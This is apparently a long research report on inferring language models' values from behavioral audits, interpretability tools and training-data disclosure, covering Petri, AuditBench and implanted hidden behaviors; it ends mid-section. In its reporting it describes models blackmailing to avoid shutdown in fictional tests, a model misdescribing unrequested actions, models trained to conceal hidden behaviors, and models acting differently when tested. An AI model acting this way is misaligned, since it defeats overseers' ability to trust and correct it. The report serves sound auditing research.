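# Behavioral auditing versus training-data transparency as ways of knowing a language model's values

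## What it means to know a model's values, and what evidence there is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a vast collection of text. They then train it further to act as an assistant. People ask these assistants about politics, health, money and each other, and the answers often favor one view. For example, one model may describe a government favorably while another describes it harshly.

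Anyone who wants to know a language model's values can examine the finished model or the material used to train it. A behavioral audit infers the model's values from its responses and actions in chosen situations. An internal audit also examines the weights, or the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. Training-data transparency means giving outsiders information about the data a model learned from, or access to the data itself.

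### Values as dispositions

A model's values, as the term is used here, are its stable dispositions to favor some outcomes, people or positions over others across many situations, whether or not it has feelings. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) take the same approach to belief in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, where a model believes something if treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict its behavior.

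Stability is the hardest part of the definition to meet, because a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random. It can give different answers to the same question, and a small change in wording can reverse its answer. For that reason, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) represents a model's values as a statistical distribution instead of one fixed answer.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measure how stable models' political stances are. They took 239 policy statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries, including one about free childcare for all parents at least three days a week. They put each statement to the models in six wordings, including a negation and a reversal of meaning, under twelve different instructions, and repeated each combination thirty times, which gives 2,160 answers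 per statement. They scored each answer between −1 and 1 according to which side of a policy it supports, and averaged the scores over all statements on that policy to get the model's stance. A stance near 1 or −1 means that the model's answers support the same side almost regardless of how the question is put. A stance near 0 means that its answers vary, or that they firmly support opposite sides on different statements and the scores cancel out. Asking a question only once would not reveal that a model's answers vary, because the single answer would still sound definite.

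Some of the variation comes from the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that companies deploying a model usually put ahead of the user's words. *EigenBench* (2025), a method in which language models grade one another's answers against a stated set of values, compared five models under five prompts: neutral, utilitarian, taoist, empathetic and corporate. The prompt explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model 21%. The 21% is evidence that something about a model persists across prompts, though the split depends on the prompts chosen, and milder ones would presumably have increased the model's share.

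A disposition can also be conditional. If a model praises a government only when people write to it in that country's language, that is still a stable disposition, but an audit in English would miss it.

### Content, origin and intent

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, gave versions of a small open model extra training on different sets of Chinese-language text and published illustrative answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?" The original model answered yes, as did the version trained further on general web text. The version trained on ordinary state-controlled news described China as a hybrid, and the version trained on government-scripted articles rejected the label "autocracy" and cited the "people's democracy".

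People arguing about such a model often conflate three questions. The question of content is whether the model favors this government across many situations or only repeats a phrase. The question of origin is where in the model's development the favoritism arose, and the question of intent is whether anyone meant it to be there.

A chatbot's praise for a government can have several causes, which look the same to a user. The developer may have trained the model to flatter the government because the law required it, or may have gathered web pages in the country's language without noticing how many of them repeated state newspapers. Paid raters may have preferred the more polite answer. The company that runs the chatbot may have added a line to the system prompt.

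A political or moral slant in a model is an imposed ideology if a developer, a state or another party put it there on purpose. It is an unexamined default if nobody chose it and it entered through ordinary choices of data. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* makes a similar distinction between biases that models inherit from a society's text and restrictions that companies build in under government compulsion. The distinction can be hard to apply. Waight and colleagues describe a case in which the Chinese state scripted news to sway readers, and developers then collected it from the web. They believe the state's influence on the models has so far been unintentional, which would make the slant an unexamined default. It would become an imposed ideology if a state began to publish text in order to get it into training data, which they worry could happen.

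Knowing which values a developer intended a model to have does not establish which values it has, either. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, but they concede that training is imperfect and that a given version of Claude "could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views".

### How a model is made, and what record each stage leaves

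Training has several stages, and a slant can enter at any of them. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the data for every stage, the code, and the intermediate versions of the models.

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. For Olmo 3 this meant up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) from sources such as web crawls and academic PDFs. Values can enter through the selection of which pages a crawler visits, which ones a filter discards and which sources the developer repeats for emphasis, even if nobody intends a slant. Outsiders seldom get a complete record, which would contain the corpus, the crawling rules and the filtering code. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*,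 points out that nobody outside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI knows how their crawlers decide which pages to collect, and that these decisions can overrepresent older, well-linked, English-language institutional sources.

Some developers explain their choice of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, describes extra filtering to remove state propaganda from Russian-language web text. The developers' reason is that Russian law suppresses alternative views on certain topics, so crawled text on those topics tends to carry only the state-endorsed view. Readers who disagree with the filter can still see what problem the developers meant it to correct.

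Olmo 3 then went through a shorter "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Its developers included instructions and worked reasoning in this text to prepare the model for later stages. An outsider who inspected only the data from those later stages would therefore miss some of the earliest examples that taught the model to act as an assistant.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant in several stages. It commonly starts with example answers, which the model learns to imitate. The writers of these answers, whether people or machines, determine how cautious or partisan a good reply sounds. The record of this stage consists of the prompts, the answers and the instructions to the writers. In the next stage, preference comparison, the developer assembles pairs of answers, marks one in each pair as better, and trains the model toward the better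 ones. The record of this stage should include both the pairs and the guidelines for choosing between them, because even a bland guideline such as "prefer the respectful answer" could end up favoring a government it never mentions.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule or a second model grades each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Because the model writes much of its own training text during this stage, an outsider would need the tasks, the scoring method and the logs of the attempts to know what it was trained on.

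Comparing a model before and after post-training gives a rough idea of what post-training changed. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave an 18-item psychological questionnaire about the world to the pretrained and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The pretrained version scored within the human range on whether the world is good, safe and alive, while the post-trained version scored significantly lower on all three. The shift must have come from post-training, but Meta used several post-training methods, and the comparison doesn't show which of them caused it.

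What a training stage leaves out can matter as much as what it contains. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests, for instance to avoid being shut down. They attributed the behavior largely to a gap in the safety training, which consisted overwhelmingly of ordinary chats and included no cases in which the model used software tools. In the tests, the model seems to have fallen back on unexamined expectations from its pretraining text, most likely from science fiction about AI. No single document in the safety data would have revealed the gap, and only someone with a fairly complete view of the data could have noticed it.

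Synthetic data, which is training text written by a model instead of a person, can appear at any stage of training. A record of this data has to include the instructions used to generate it. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write a small dataset of advice on ethical dilemmas and then rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without the rewriting step, the trained model's misbehavior rate was 19%, about nineteen times the rate with it. A note that the dataset "contains synthetic text" would not distinguish the two versions.

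The system prompt comes last and is not part of training. It leaves no trace in the weights or the training data, so the only record of it is the prompt itself. If our model praises the government because of one line an operator wrote in the prompt, searching the training data won't reveal the cause.

### What responses, internals and inputs can show

Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, compare testing a model through its responses to crash-testing a car. Full access to the model would also let an auditor inspect every component.

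A behavioral audit of a model that praises a government would ask it about many governments, in many wordings and languages. Waight and colleagues did a version of this with commercial models, which answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favorably in Chinese than in English. This is good evidence of what the models' values are. It also hints at where those values came from, since Chinese-language training text should have the most influence on answers in Chinese. But Chinese text that the state didn't influence might also be more favorable to China than English text is, and Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone.

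An internal audit might find a pattern of activations that appears whenever the model is about to favor the government. The auditor could then suppress the pattern and see whether the praise stops. If it does, that would suggest that one disposition produces many separate answers. This would be evidence about what the model values, but it would not identify who put the disposition there.

Training inputs are the most direct evidence of where a model's values came from and whether anyone intended them. An investigator might find thousands of state-scripted articles in the corpus, or an instruction to raters about how to discuss the ruling party. But either might have had little effect on the model.

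These kinds of evidence sometimes overlap, because a model's responses can expose a training input that outsiders have not seen. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not part of its system prompt. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training, and the company later published the constitution in full.

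### Levels of data transparency

"Transparency" can mean anything from a paragraph on a website to a copy of the training corpus. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish two levels of documentation and three of access. The examples in the right-hand column apply their scheme to the government-praising model.

| Level | What outsiders receive | What it could reveal about the praise |
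|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size, sources, filtering steps, use of synthetic data | News sites in the government's language are a major source |
| 1b. Supply chain | Who collected, licensed and labeled the data, and on what terms | A state news agency licensed its archive to the developer |
| 2a. Membership queries | A yes or no on whether a given document is in the data | A particular state editorial is in the corpus |
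| 2b. Partial access | Samples of the data, or the prompts for generating synthetic text | State-scripted text is common; a generation prompt asks for praise |
| 2c. Full access | The entire dataset for one or more stages | How much state text there is, and how little criticism |

California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, which belong to the documentation levels. At every level, an outsider must check both whether the developer used the data it disclosed and whether it disclosed all the data it used. Shen and colleagues consider the second check very difficult for anyone who doesn't already know which missing data to test for. For example, a developer could publish its real, harmless pretraining corpus and withhold the few thousand preference pairs that produced the praise.

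Orr argues that knowing what a dataset contains gives little insight into why that content is there. Generation prompts and rater guidelines reveal more about those reasons than raw text does, because people write them to specify what they want.

### The two positions

One side holds that the finished model is better evidence than its training data, because people are affected by the model's behavior, which can be observed only in the model itself. Cen and colleagues note that the same dataset can yield a discriminatory system or a fair one, depending on how the developer uses it, so someone reading the data can at best infer a range of likely models. Shen and colleagues, though interested in disclosure, agree that representative data is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model, since a developer can give some examples more weight than others. Auditors can test the system people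 use without relying on the developer's account of its data. If the model praises a government, tests can measure how strongly and in which languages, and the effect on users is the same however the model came to do so.

The other side holds that only the training data exposes intent, imposed ideology and unexamined defaults. Auditors test for the slants they think of, so they are likely to miss defaults that nobody has examined. When a test does find a slant, its source remains unknown, and Ceron and colleagues argue that work on model outputs alone cannot identify where political opinions come from. Developers know what data they used, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this among the critical information that outsiders lack. A developer with something to hide can train a model to do well on familiar tests, but the corpus, the guidelines and the generation prompts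 would still show what it had done. Even Cen and colleagues, who rate access to the trained model highest, grant that the data and the training procedure bear on a developer's intentions. On this view, the public most needs to know whether a model's warmth toward a government came from a ministry, the instructions given to raters or carelessly collected web data, and a score for that warmth doesn't show which.

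## Inferring values from what a model says and does

Behavioral audits of any scale follow roughly the same steps. The auditor chooses situations in which a value would affect the model's answer, words each one in several ways, and collects several answers to each wording. The auditor then scores the answers and looks for a pattern that holds across wordings and repeated answers.

### The steps of an audit

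An audit can reveal only the values that affect a model's behavior in the situations the auditor chooses. A preference for one government won't change how a model explains boiling an egg, so the auditor has to find topics where that preference affects the answers.

The easiest source of situations is a question battery, a fixed list of questions that auditors often borrow from questionnaires psychologists wrote for people. Batteries make models easy to compare, but they mostly record what a model says about itself. In a value conflict, the model has to choose between values it may claim to hold equally, such as honesty and kindness when a user wants an opinion on a bad poem. In an agentic scenario, the model gets a task and software tools, and the auditor watches what it does. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave coding assistants impossible tasks to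 see whether they would cheat, and pressured them to support a bad change to a program.

Different kinds of test can give conflicting results for the same model. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Gu and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences models state with those their choices reveal and found that the two diverged substantially. An auditor who uses only a questionnaire may therefore learn little beyond how a model describes itself.

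Rewording a prompt shows how much of a result comes from the phrasing. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used five versions of each prompt. Scores on a 40-item values questionnaire varied across the versions by 9.3% of their average, while decisions in concrete scenarios varied by only 2.5%. This is one reason to prefer scenarios, or at least to reword questionnaires more thoroughly.

Repeated sampling helps account for the randomness in a model's answers. *Do LLMs Have Values?* ran the same queries five times on two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, with the randomness set low. More than half of the queries that asked for an emoji to match a tweet got inconsistent answers, although both models were highly consistent on mathematical reasoning. A small number of samples can still be misleading. If a model praises a government in 60% of its answers, there is about a 37% chance that no more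 than five of ten sampled answers will praise it.

Scoring is easy when the model picks A or B, but free text has to be read. Because an audit can produce thousands of transcripts, the reader is usually another language model, known as the judge. Slater and colleagues used three judges, whose ratings of how badly a model had behaved agreed only moderately, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A judge may also refuse to give a rating, as one did for 126 of 893 audit transcripts in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). Most of those 126 transcripts were about weapons or hacking, topics on which an auditor would most want a score.

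Auditors need a comparison to interpret a pattern in a model's answers. A model that praises one government may praise all of them, in which case the praise reflects politeness rather than a preference for that government. Auditors usually check this by asking the same questions about other governments and asking them of other models.

### How stable measured values are

Inferring a model's values from its behavior assumes that the behavior follows a stable pattern. When researchers first gave models questionnaires designed for humans, the results changed with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the format of the answers, as Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues recount in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026). Later studies made models choose between two options, which gave more stable results. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes.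 The models' preferences were coherent and stayed consistent when the questions were rephrased or translated into seven languages. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems, including stable rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another.

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether those value systems also stay the same when the task changes. They had five models make the same kinds of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. They collected more than 1.2 million choices. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has better "vibes" or is more democratic. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task altered the choices significantly in 37% of comparisons. Rewording the question did so in 10%, and changing the amount of randomness did so in 5%.

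The other experiment covered 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and the model's own shutdown. Trhlik and colleagues used the model's choices to calculate a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more often the model prefers that outcome. The broad order hardly depended on the task, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from two tasks, where 1 means identical rankings. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The ratio of two utilities, which serves as the exchange rate between the outcomes, was even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

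These differences could change an audit's conclusion. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts. An auditor who used only the school essay would have reported an alarming result that an auditor who used only a bare question would not have seen. Without a task, all five models leaned further toward rich Western countries and their peers than they did on average, so the bare question isn't a neutral baseline either.

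The broad ordering counts as a value because it holds across many situations. An exchange rate, such as a number of dollars per life, counts only if the claim also names the context. Trhlik and colleagues did not establish whether changing the task changes the model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user wants to hear.

Models with the same scores can also differ in how stable their preferences are. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared models that had reached similar preferences through different sequences of post-training. The experimenters then pressured the models to abandon those preferences, for example by attributing the opposing group's usual answer to some source, or by telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and choose that answer. How often a model gave way depended largely on the preference it had acquired in the first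 stage of post-training. An ordinary test battery would have scored these models alike, but an auditor could tell them apart by applying the same pressure. Someone with the training record would have had reason to expect the difference.

### Automated auditors

Writing situations by hand and reading every transcript is slow, so models now do much of the work. The best-known tool is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The current major version, Petri 3.0, came out in May 2026. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that an independent nonprofit took over its development at the same time.

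Petri uses three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an audit starts from a seed, a short description of a situation to explore. One seed concerns flattery toward a user in a manic episode. The auditor uses the seed to invent the user, write a system prompt for the target, and hold a conversation of up to 30 turns. It also makes up the results of any software tools the target tries to use. If the target resists, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. The judge reads the transcript, scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as flattery or awareness of being tested, and cites the messages each score is based on.

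Petri comes with more than 170 seeds for a broad search. An add-on called Bloom examines one trait more closely by generating a set of scenarios from a description of the behavior. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* lists political bias among more than 20 built-in behaviors. Another add-on, Dish, runs the target inside the software it uses in deployment. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* recommends this add-on for measuring how a deployed coding assistant behaves, since a model may act differently with its real instructions and tools than with ones an auditor made up.

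A Petri score means little by itself. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that a model's average score depends on how many seeds could bring out the behavior at all, and that this mix is largely arbitrary. If half the seeds could bring out deception, every model would look more deceptive. Comparisons between models are more informative because all are tested on the same seeds. Anthropic ran 181 seeds with two different auditors on each model, and three judges scored every transcript. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when the auditor asked about them.

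*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) supports this relative use. It found that most of the variation in Petri's score for "concerning" behavior came from the target, with small contributions from the auditor and the judge.

Changing an auditor's instructions can greatly change an audit's results. Slater and colleagues gave some auditors transcripts of the target's earlier performance on a test of cheating at impossible coding tasks. Scores for cheating rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. A summary of what the test was about produced most of the same increase, so the auditor seems to have benefited mainly from a clearer idea of what to look for. When the auditor was given a real program to use as inspiration, scores fell in two pairings, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. Because the targets stayed the same throughout, a low score may mean only that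 the auditor didn't know how to provoke the behavior.

### AuditBench: scoring auditors against a known answer

Nobody knows the true values of an ordinary model, so auditing one can't show whether the audit method works. Researchers can instead test the method on a model with an implanted trait. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench* and released them in March. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user or self-promotion, are obvious in most conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts. One model subtly prefers Russia's interests in policy discussions, another is skeptical of AI regulation when specific laws come up, and a third gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

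The researchers implanted each behavior in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 example conversations in which an assistant displayed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other set on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 had displayed the behavior, and then told those models that they were PRISM-4.

Many of these models admitted their behavior when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The researchers therefore collected confessions, rewrote them to remove the admission, and trained the models again. One version of this training had the model imitate the rewritten answers. A stronger version also marked the original confessions as bad examples. The 56 models cover every combination of 14 behaviors, two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confessions. In the March release,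 Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the confession rate on test prompts fell after the stronger version from about 51% to about 2% for the document-trained models, and from about 9% to about 1% for the conversation-trained ones.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After investigating, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and it succeeded if a judge found at least one of them correct. The auditor ran 16 times per model in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

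Three of the tools bypass the model's usual behavior as an assistant. In prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the model's answer, and the model has to continue from them. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, it continues raw text outside any chat. The agent could use these tools by hand or have a second model write up to 100 varied prompts at a time and return all the results.

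In the March release, the agent with chat alone succeeded about 37% of the time, and the best prompting tools exceeded 50%. The researchers later found an error in the data for the stronger anti-confession training, which had taught some models to write the user's lines. They corrected it, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. The current figures are similar:

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
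|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | 58.0% |
| User sampling, automated | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | 51.6% |
| Any of the same three tools, used by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of Petri's default audits | 30.9% |
| Altered activations meant to make the target honest | 22.3% |

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behavior. Automated text completion succeeded on 86.6% of runs against document-trained models with the weaker anti-confession training, and on 82.6% with the stronger. These models had learned their behavior from documents that described it, so when a prompt looked like the start of a document, they could continue with a similar description. The conversation-trained models were trained only on demonstrations of the behavior, so they had no such text to reproduce. On the conversation-trained models with the stronger anti-confession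 training, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse than plain chat.

The five tools that used the model's internals helped less than the best prompting tools. On document-trained models with the weaker anti-confession training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Their outputs were long and noisy, and some were misleading. For example, when the researchers altered a model's activations to make it more honest, it often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent then investigated them. Three of the tools read activations only from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, which probably gave context-dependent behaviors little chance to appear.

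Even so, an internal tool sometimes helped. On one of the document-trained models, the agent identified the opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone. A tool that listed concepts active inside the model showed several related to AI governance, and with that hint the agent succeeded in eight runs. Automated prefilling and text completion did better still, with 15 successful runs each.

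Good tools often failed to help because the agent used them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion by hand, the agent never tried it. When it had Petri's results, it put only about a third as many of its own questions to the target. Having those results raised its success at identifying a model that defers to users who are wrong from 17 of 64 runs to 41, but lowered its success on a model with strong views about animal welfare from 60 of 64 to 37.

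Even with the evidence, the agent often failed to identify the hidden behavior. Petri's summaries described one model's enthusiasm growing during a conversation, which was the hidden behavior, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Checking whether evidence fits a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the hypothesis. One of the study's clearest successes depended on doing both. The agent prompted the model that favors Anthropic researchers to write messages as a user, and some of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies and identified the favoritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had implanted it.

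These rates don't carry over directly to ordinary audits. The AuditBench agent knew there was a hidden behavior to find, and a successful run could still include nine wrong guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on one narrow behavior may leave clearer traces than a value that emerged gradually from varied data. But a more capable agent might use the tools better. Some audits may also have failed because the model showed the trait only weakly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller base model, Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their supposed behavior in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the base model did.

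### The arithmetic of rare dispositions

Some traits appear so rarely that even a perfect judge with well-written questions would probably miss them. Suppose a model shows a trait in 1 of every 10,000 situations, and an auditor tests 1,000 situations drawn independently and at random from those that arise in use. The chance that every test misses the trait is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90.5%, so the auditor has about a 9.5% chance of seeing it at least once. The auditor would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance. If the model has a million conversations a day, users will see the trait about a hundred times a day.

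The same arithmetic limits what a clean result can prove. If a trait's true rate is 0.1%, 3,000 tests have about a 5% chance of all coming up clean. An auditor with 3,000 clean tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests. The trait in the example, with a rate of 0.01%, would be missed by all 3,000 tests about 74% of the time. If the judge detects only half of the cases, the chance of catching the trait in 1,000 tests falls by about half, to 4.9%.

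Auditors, however, write tests for the problems they have thought of instead of sampling at random from what users ask, so the mix of tests may not match the mix of real requests. A clean result puts an upper limit on how often the trait appears in situations like those tested, but the rate in actual use may be very different. If a model favors people who say they work at Anthropic, and no test mentions an employer, even a million tests will not reveal the bias. The model may also recognize a test and behave better than usual.

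Audits also provide less information when they resemble one another. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) ran 1,500 Petri audits on each version of a model, but these were 100 variations on each of 15 kinds of failure, and scores within each kind tended to be alike. Under the standard correction from survey statistics, a correlation of only 0.05 within each kind would make the 1,500 audits about as informative as 250 independent ones. If no audit found a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would then be roughly 1.2% instead of 0.2%.

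Choosing tests deliberately can also help an auditor find rare traits. A trait that appears in one conversation in 10,000 may appear in nearly every conversation that mentions a particular employer or law. An auditor who suspects that trigger can find the trait in a few tries. Knowing what to suspect is harder, but a description of the training data could suggest triggers to test.

### Why behavior alone does not settle what a model values

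Suppose the auditor can predict exactly what the model will do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even this would not determine what an agent wants. They wrote about people, but their argument applies to any agent.

An agent can be modeled as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, scores each action in each situation by how much the agent wants to take it. The planner, p, turns those wants into behavior and includes all of the agent's skill, bias and error. The resulting behavior is called the policy, π, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R, which is like having to find two numbers from their sum.

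A model that can either praise or criticize a government, and always praises it, could have very different values. It might assign praise a reward of 1 and criticism 0, with a planner that always chooses the action with the highest reward. It might instead assign praise −1 and criticism 0, with a planner that always chooses the lowest. Or it might be indifferent, with a reward of 0 for everything and a planner that produces praise regardless. All three explanations predict the same behavior, so observing more of it cannot distinguish them. With a suitable planner, any reward function can fit any policy.

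Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account of an agent's behavior doesn't reliably identify its values, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the account. Reversing both the reward (what the agent wants) and the planner (how it acts on what it wants) adds little more than two minus signs, so an account and its opposite are about equally simple. A reasonable account, in which the agent mostly pursues its aims but makes certain characteristic mistakes, is probably more complicated than the absurd ones because it has to specify the mistakes. People can infer what others want because they share assumptions about what counts as rational, and those assumptions don't come from observation alone.

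In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong gives an example of behavior with several plausible explanations. An agent keeps pressing one button until an observer flips a switch, then keeps pressing another. The switch may have forced the agent to act against its wishes, freed it to follow them, or changed what it wants. Similarly, if a language model is neutral about a government until an operator's system prompt makes it enthusiastic, its behavior does not show whether the prompt suppressed its values, let it express them, or replaced them.

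Commenters on Armstrong's post replied that plenty of natural assumptions are available. One pointed out that someone who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich has given good evidence that he doesn't want to stab himself. Armstrong agreed that any particular absurd account is easy to reject, but he thought a few obvious assumptions would still leave far too many possible accounts.

Another reply is that predicting behavior may be enough. The same commenter argued that if nobody built the agent out of a planner and a reward function, no division of it into those two parts is the true one, though some are more useful than others. The definition of values used here doesn't require such a division, since a stable tendency to favor a government counts as a value whatever produces it. People can also act on predictions of behavior. If a model deceives users in tests and acts outside its assigned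 tasks, its developer has enough reason not to release it, whatever the model's ultimate aim.

But this reply depends on predictions that hold in untested situations, where the explanation for a model's behavior matters again. A model might praise a government because it favors that government, because it has learned false information, or because it assumes the user is a supporter. Better information should change the answer in the second case, and a different user should change it in the third. An auditor can test for both, but only after thinking of them. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) therefore suggests working out all the objectives that fit a model's behavior, instead of settling on one. A developer could then ask how harmful the worst of them would be in untested conditions.

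If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its test results can be compatible with many different values. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that good behavior by such a model in a finite number of tests is compatible with more than one disposition. For example, a model that shares its developer's values and one that complies only when observed can produce the same transcripts.

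## Reading values from a model's internal activity

A language model processes text through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands, for every token. These numbers, called activations, carry information about the text so far and about what the model may write next. An auditor who reads them may find signs of a value that never showed in the model's answers.

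A model's activations may contain traces of a disposition that a test fails to trigger. A model trained to give reckless financial advice will probably answer a question about cooking normally, but its activations may still differ from an ordinary model's. Activations may also reveal information that the model uses without stating it. For example, if a model gives a measured answer about a government because it has recognized an audit, its activations might show this even if its answer doesn't.

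Internal audits still depend on which situations the auditor chooses, because activations change with the text the model is processing. A disposition tied to one law or one employer may therefore not appear in the activations until the text involves that law or employer.

### Tools for reading activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes each of a model's activations using a few components from a large learned dictionary. One half turns the activation into a code, and the other rebuilds the activation from that code. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes the use of many components at once. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this training does not require the components to mean anything to a person. Someone has to label them afterwards, usually by looking for what the texts that most strongly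 activate a component have in common. A component labeled "praise for the government" might instead respond to official-sounding prose. Researchers can test such labels by changing a component and observing the model's output. In an experiment with a related tool, replacing Claude Haiku 3.5's component for Texas with one for California changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento when it was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

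An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples, including questions about a model's system prompt and exercises in predicting the words just before or after a passage from its activations. They tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information, such as one that gives hints about a word but is trained never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal activity. It also often guessed wrong, and it answered even when its confidence was low because its training had not taught it to express doubt.

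An oracle can also give a correct answer without detecting anything about the model's values. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, descriptions of activations added no information beyond what was in the input text. If the text praises a government, an oracle could use only the recovered text to report that the model favors that government.

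Auditors who have an earlier version of a model can compare its activations with those of the current one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* for 33 test models, each fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran both versions of each model on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated this average difference into the words it most resembled, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate the effects of the fine-tuning. With the difference added, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice responded to an unrelated prompt with "Triple the risk to make returns?"

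An agent given these readings and five prompts identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the test models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat, which had fifty prompts. The readings came from text unrelated to the fine-tuning, so the auditor did not need to guess the trigger in these cases.

The traces were weaker when the training data was more varied. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the narrow subject weakened them considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the broad subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left minimal traces or none. A slant that a model absorbed from varied data would presumably be much harder to find this way than false facts about cakes. Half of the conversations used to implant traits in the AuditBench models were ordinary ones, which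 may be one reason internal tools helped so little there.

### How natural language autoencoders work

A sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only in terms of its fixed dictionary, and an oracle needs someone to ask it the right question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a tool that describes an activation in free text without needing a specific question. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study.

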